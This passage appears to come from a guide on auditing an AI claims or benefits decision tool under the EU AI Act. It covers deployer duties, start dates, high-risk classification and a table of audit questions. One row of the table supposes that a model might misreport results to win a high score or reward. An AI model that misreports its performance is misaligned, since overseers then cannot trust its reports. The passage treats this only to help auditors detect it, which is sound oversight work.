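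The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

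These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as deciding who gets public benefits
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I

Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

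The insurer's system would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists tools that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance as high-risk, but leaves out tools that check whether a health insurance claim is valid or work out how much to pay. A very similar tool that recommends whether someone should receive unemployment benefit is high-risk. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also give examples, which may change. So most of the protection in the insurer's case has to come from the contract itself.

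### Questions for the person judging the work

Raw counts are the best place to start for an auditor, a regulator or a manager who has to approve the system. Anyone who knows how many cases the policy accepted and how many of those were wrong can recompute the upper limit on the error rate in a minute, without trusting the vendor's summary.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | Sign of a hollow answer |
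|---|---|---|
| What counts as an error, and who decides? | A written rule, and labels from people who hadn't seen the model's answer | Another model agreed with the answer |
| The limit is 5% of what? | A formula and the counts behind it | "95% accurate" or "95% coverage" with no denominator |
| Which cases did the test leave out? | The number excluded, the reasons and what happens to such cases in use | Results only for "clear" or undisputed cases |
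| Who chose the threshold, and when? | A dated record from before the test, and a list of every threshold tried | One excellent result and no record of failures |
| Does the confidence separate right answers from wrong ones? | Acceptance rate and error rate at each threshold | A low ECE and nothing else |
| Could the result be luck? | The number of accepted cases and an upper limit on their error rate | "No errors found" in a few dozen cases |
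| Do the results hold for groups with harder cases? | Separate counts for each group that the contract names | An average over all cases |
| Is the tested system the one in use? | Matching versions, prompts and settings in the test records and live logs | A product name |
| How well do people handle the deferred cases? | Independent second decisions on a sample of them | "There is a human in the loop" |
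| What do the model and its vendor gain from a high number? | Fee terms, training rewards, and a comparison of reports under different incentives | "The model has no reason to lie" |
| Who would notice if accepted cases went wrong? | Monthly audit counts, and the chance of detecting a given rise in errors | Few complaints, or steady error rates in deferred cases |
| What happens after a breach? | A named person, a deadline and the date of the last rehearsal of a shutdown | "We would review the situation" |
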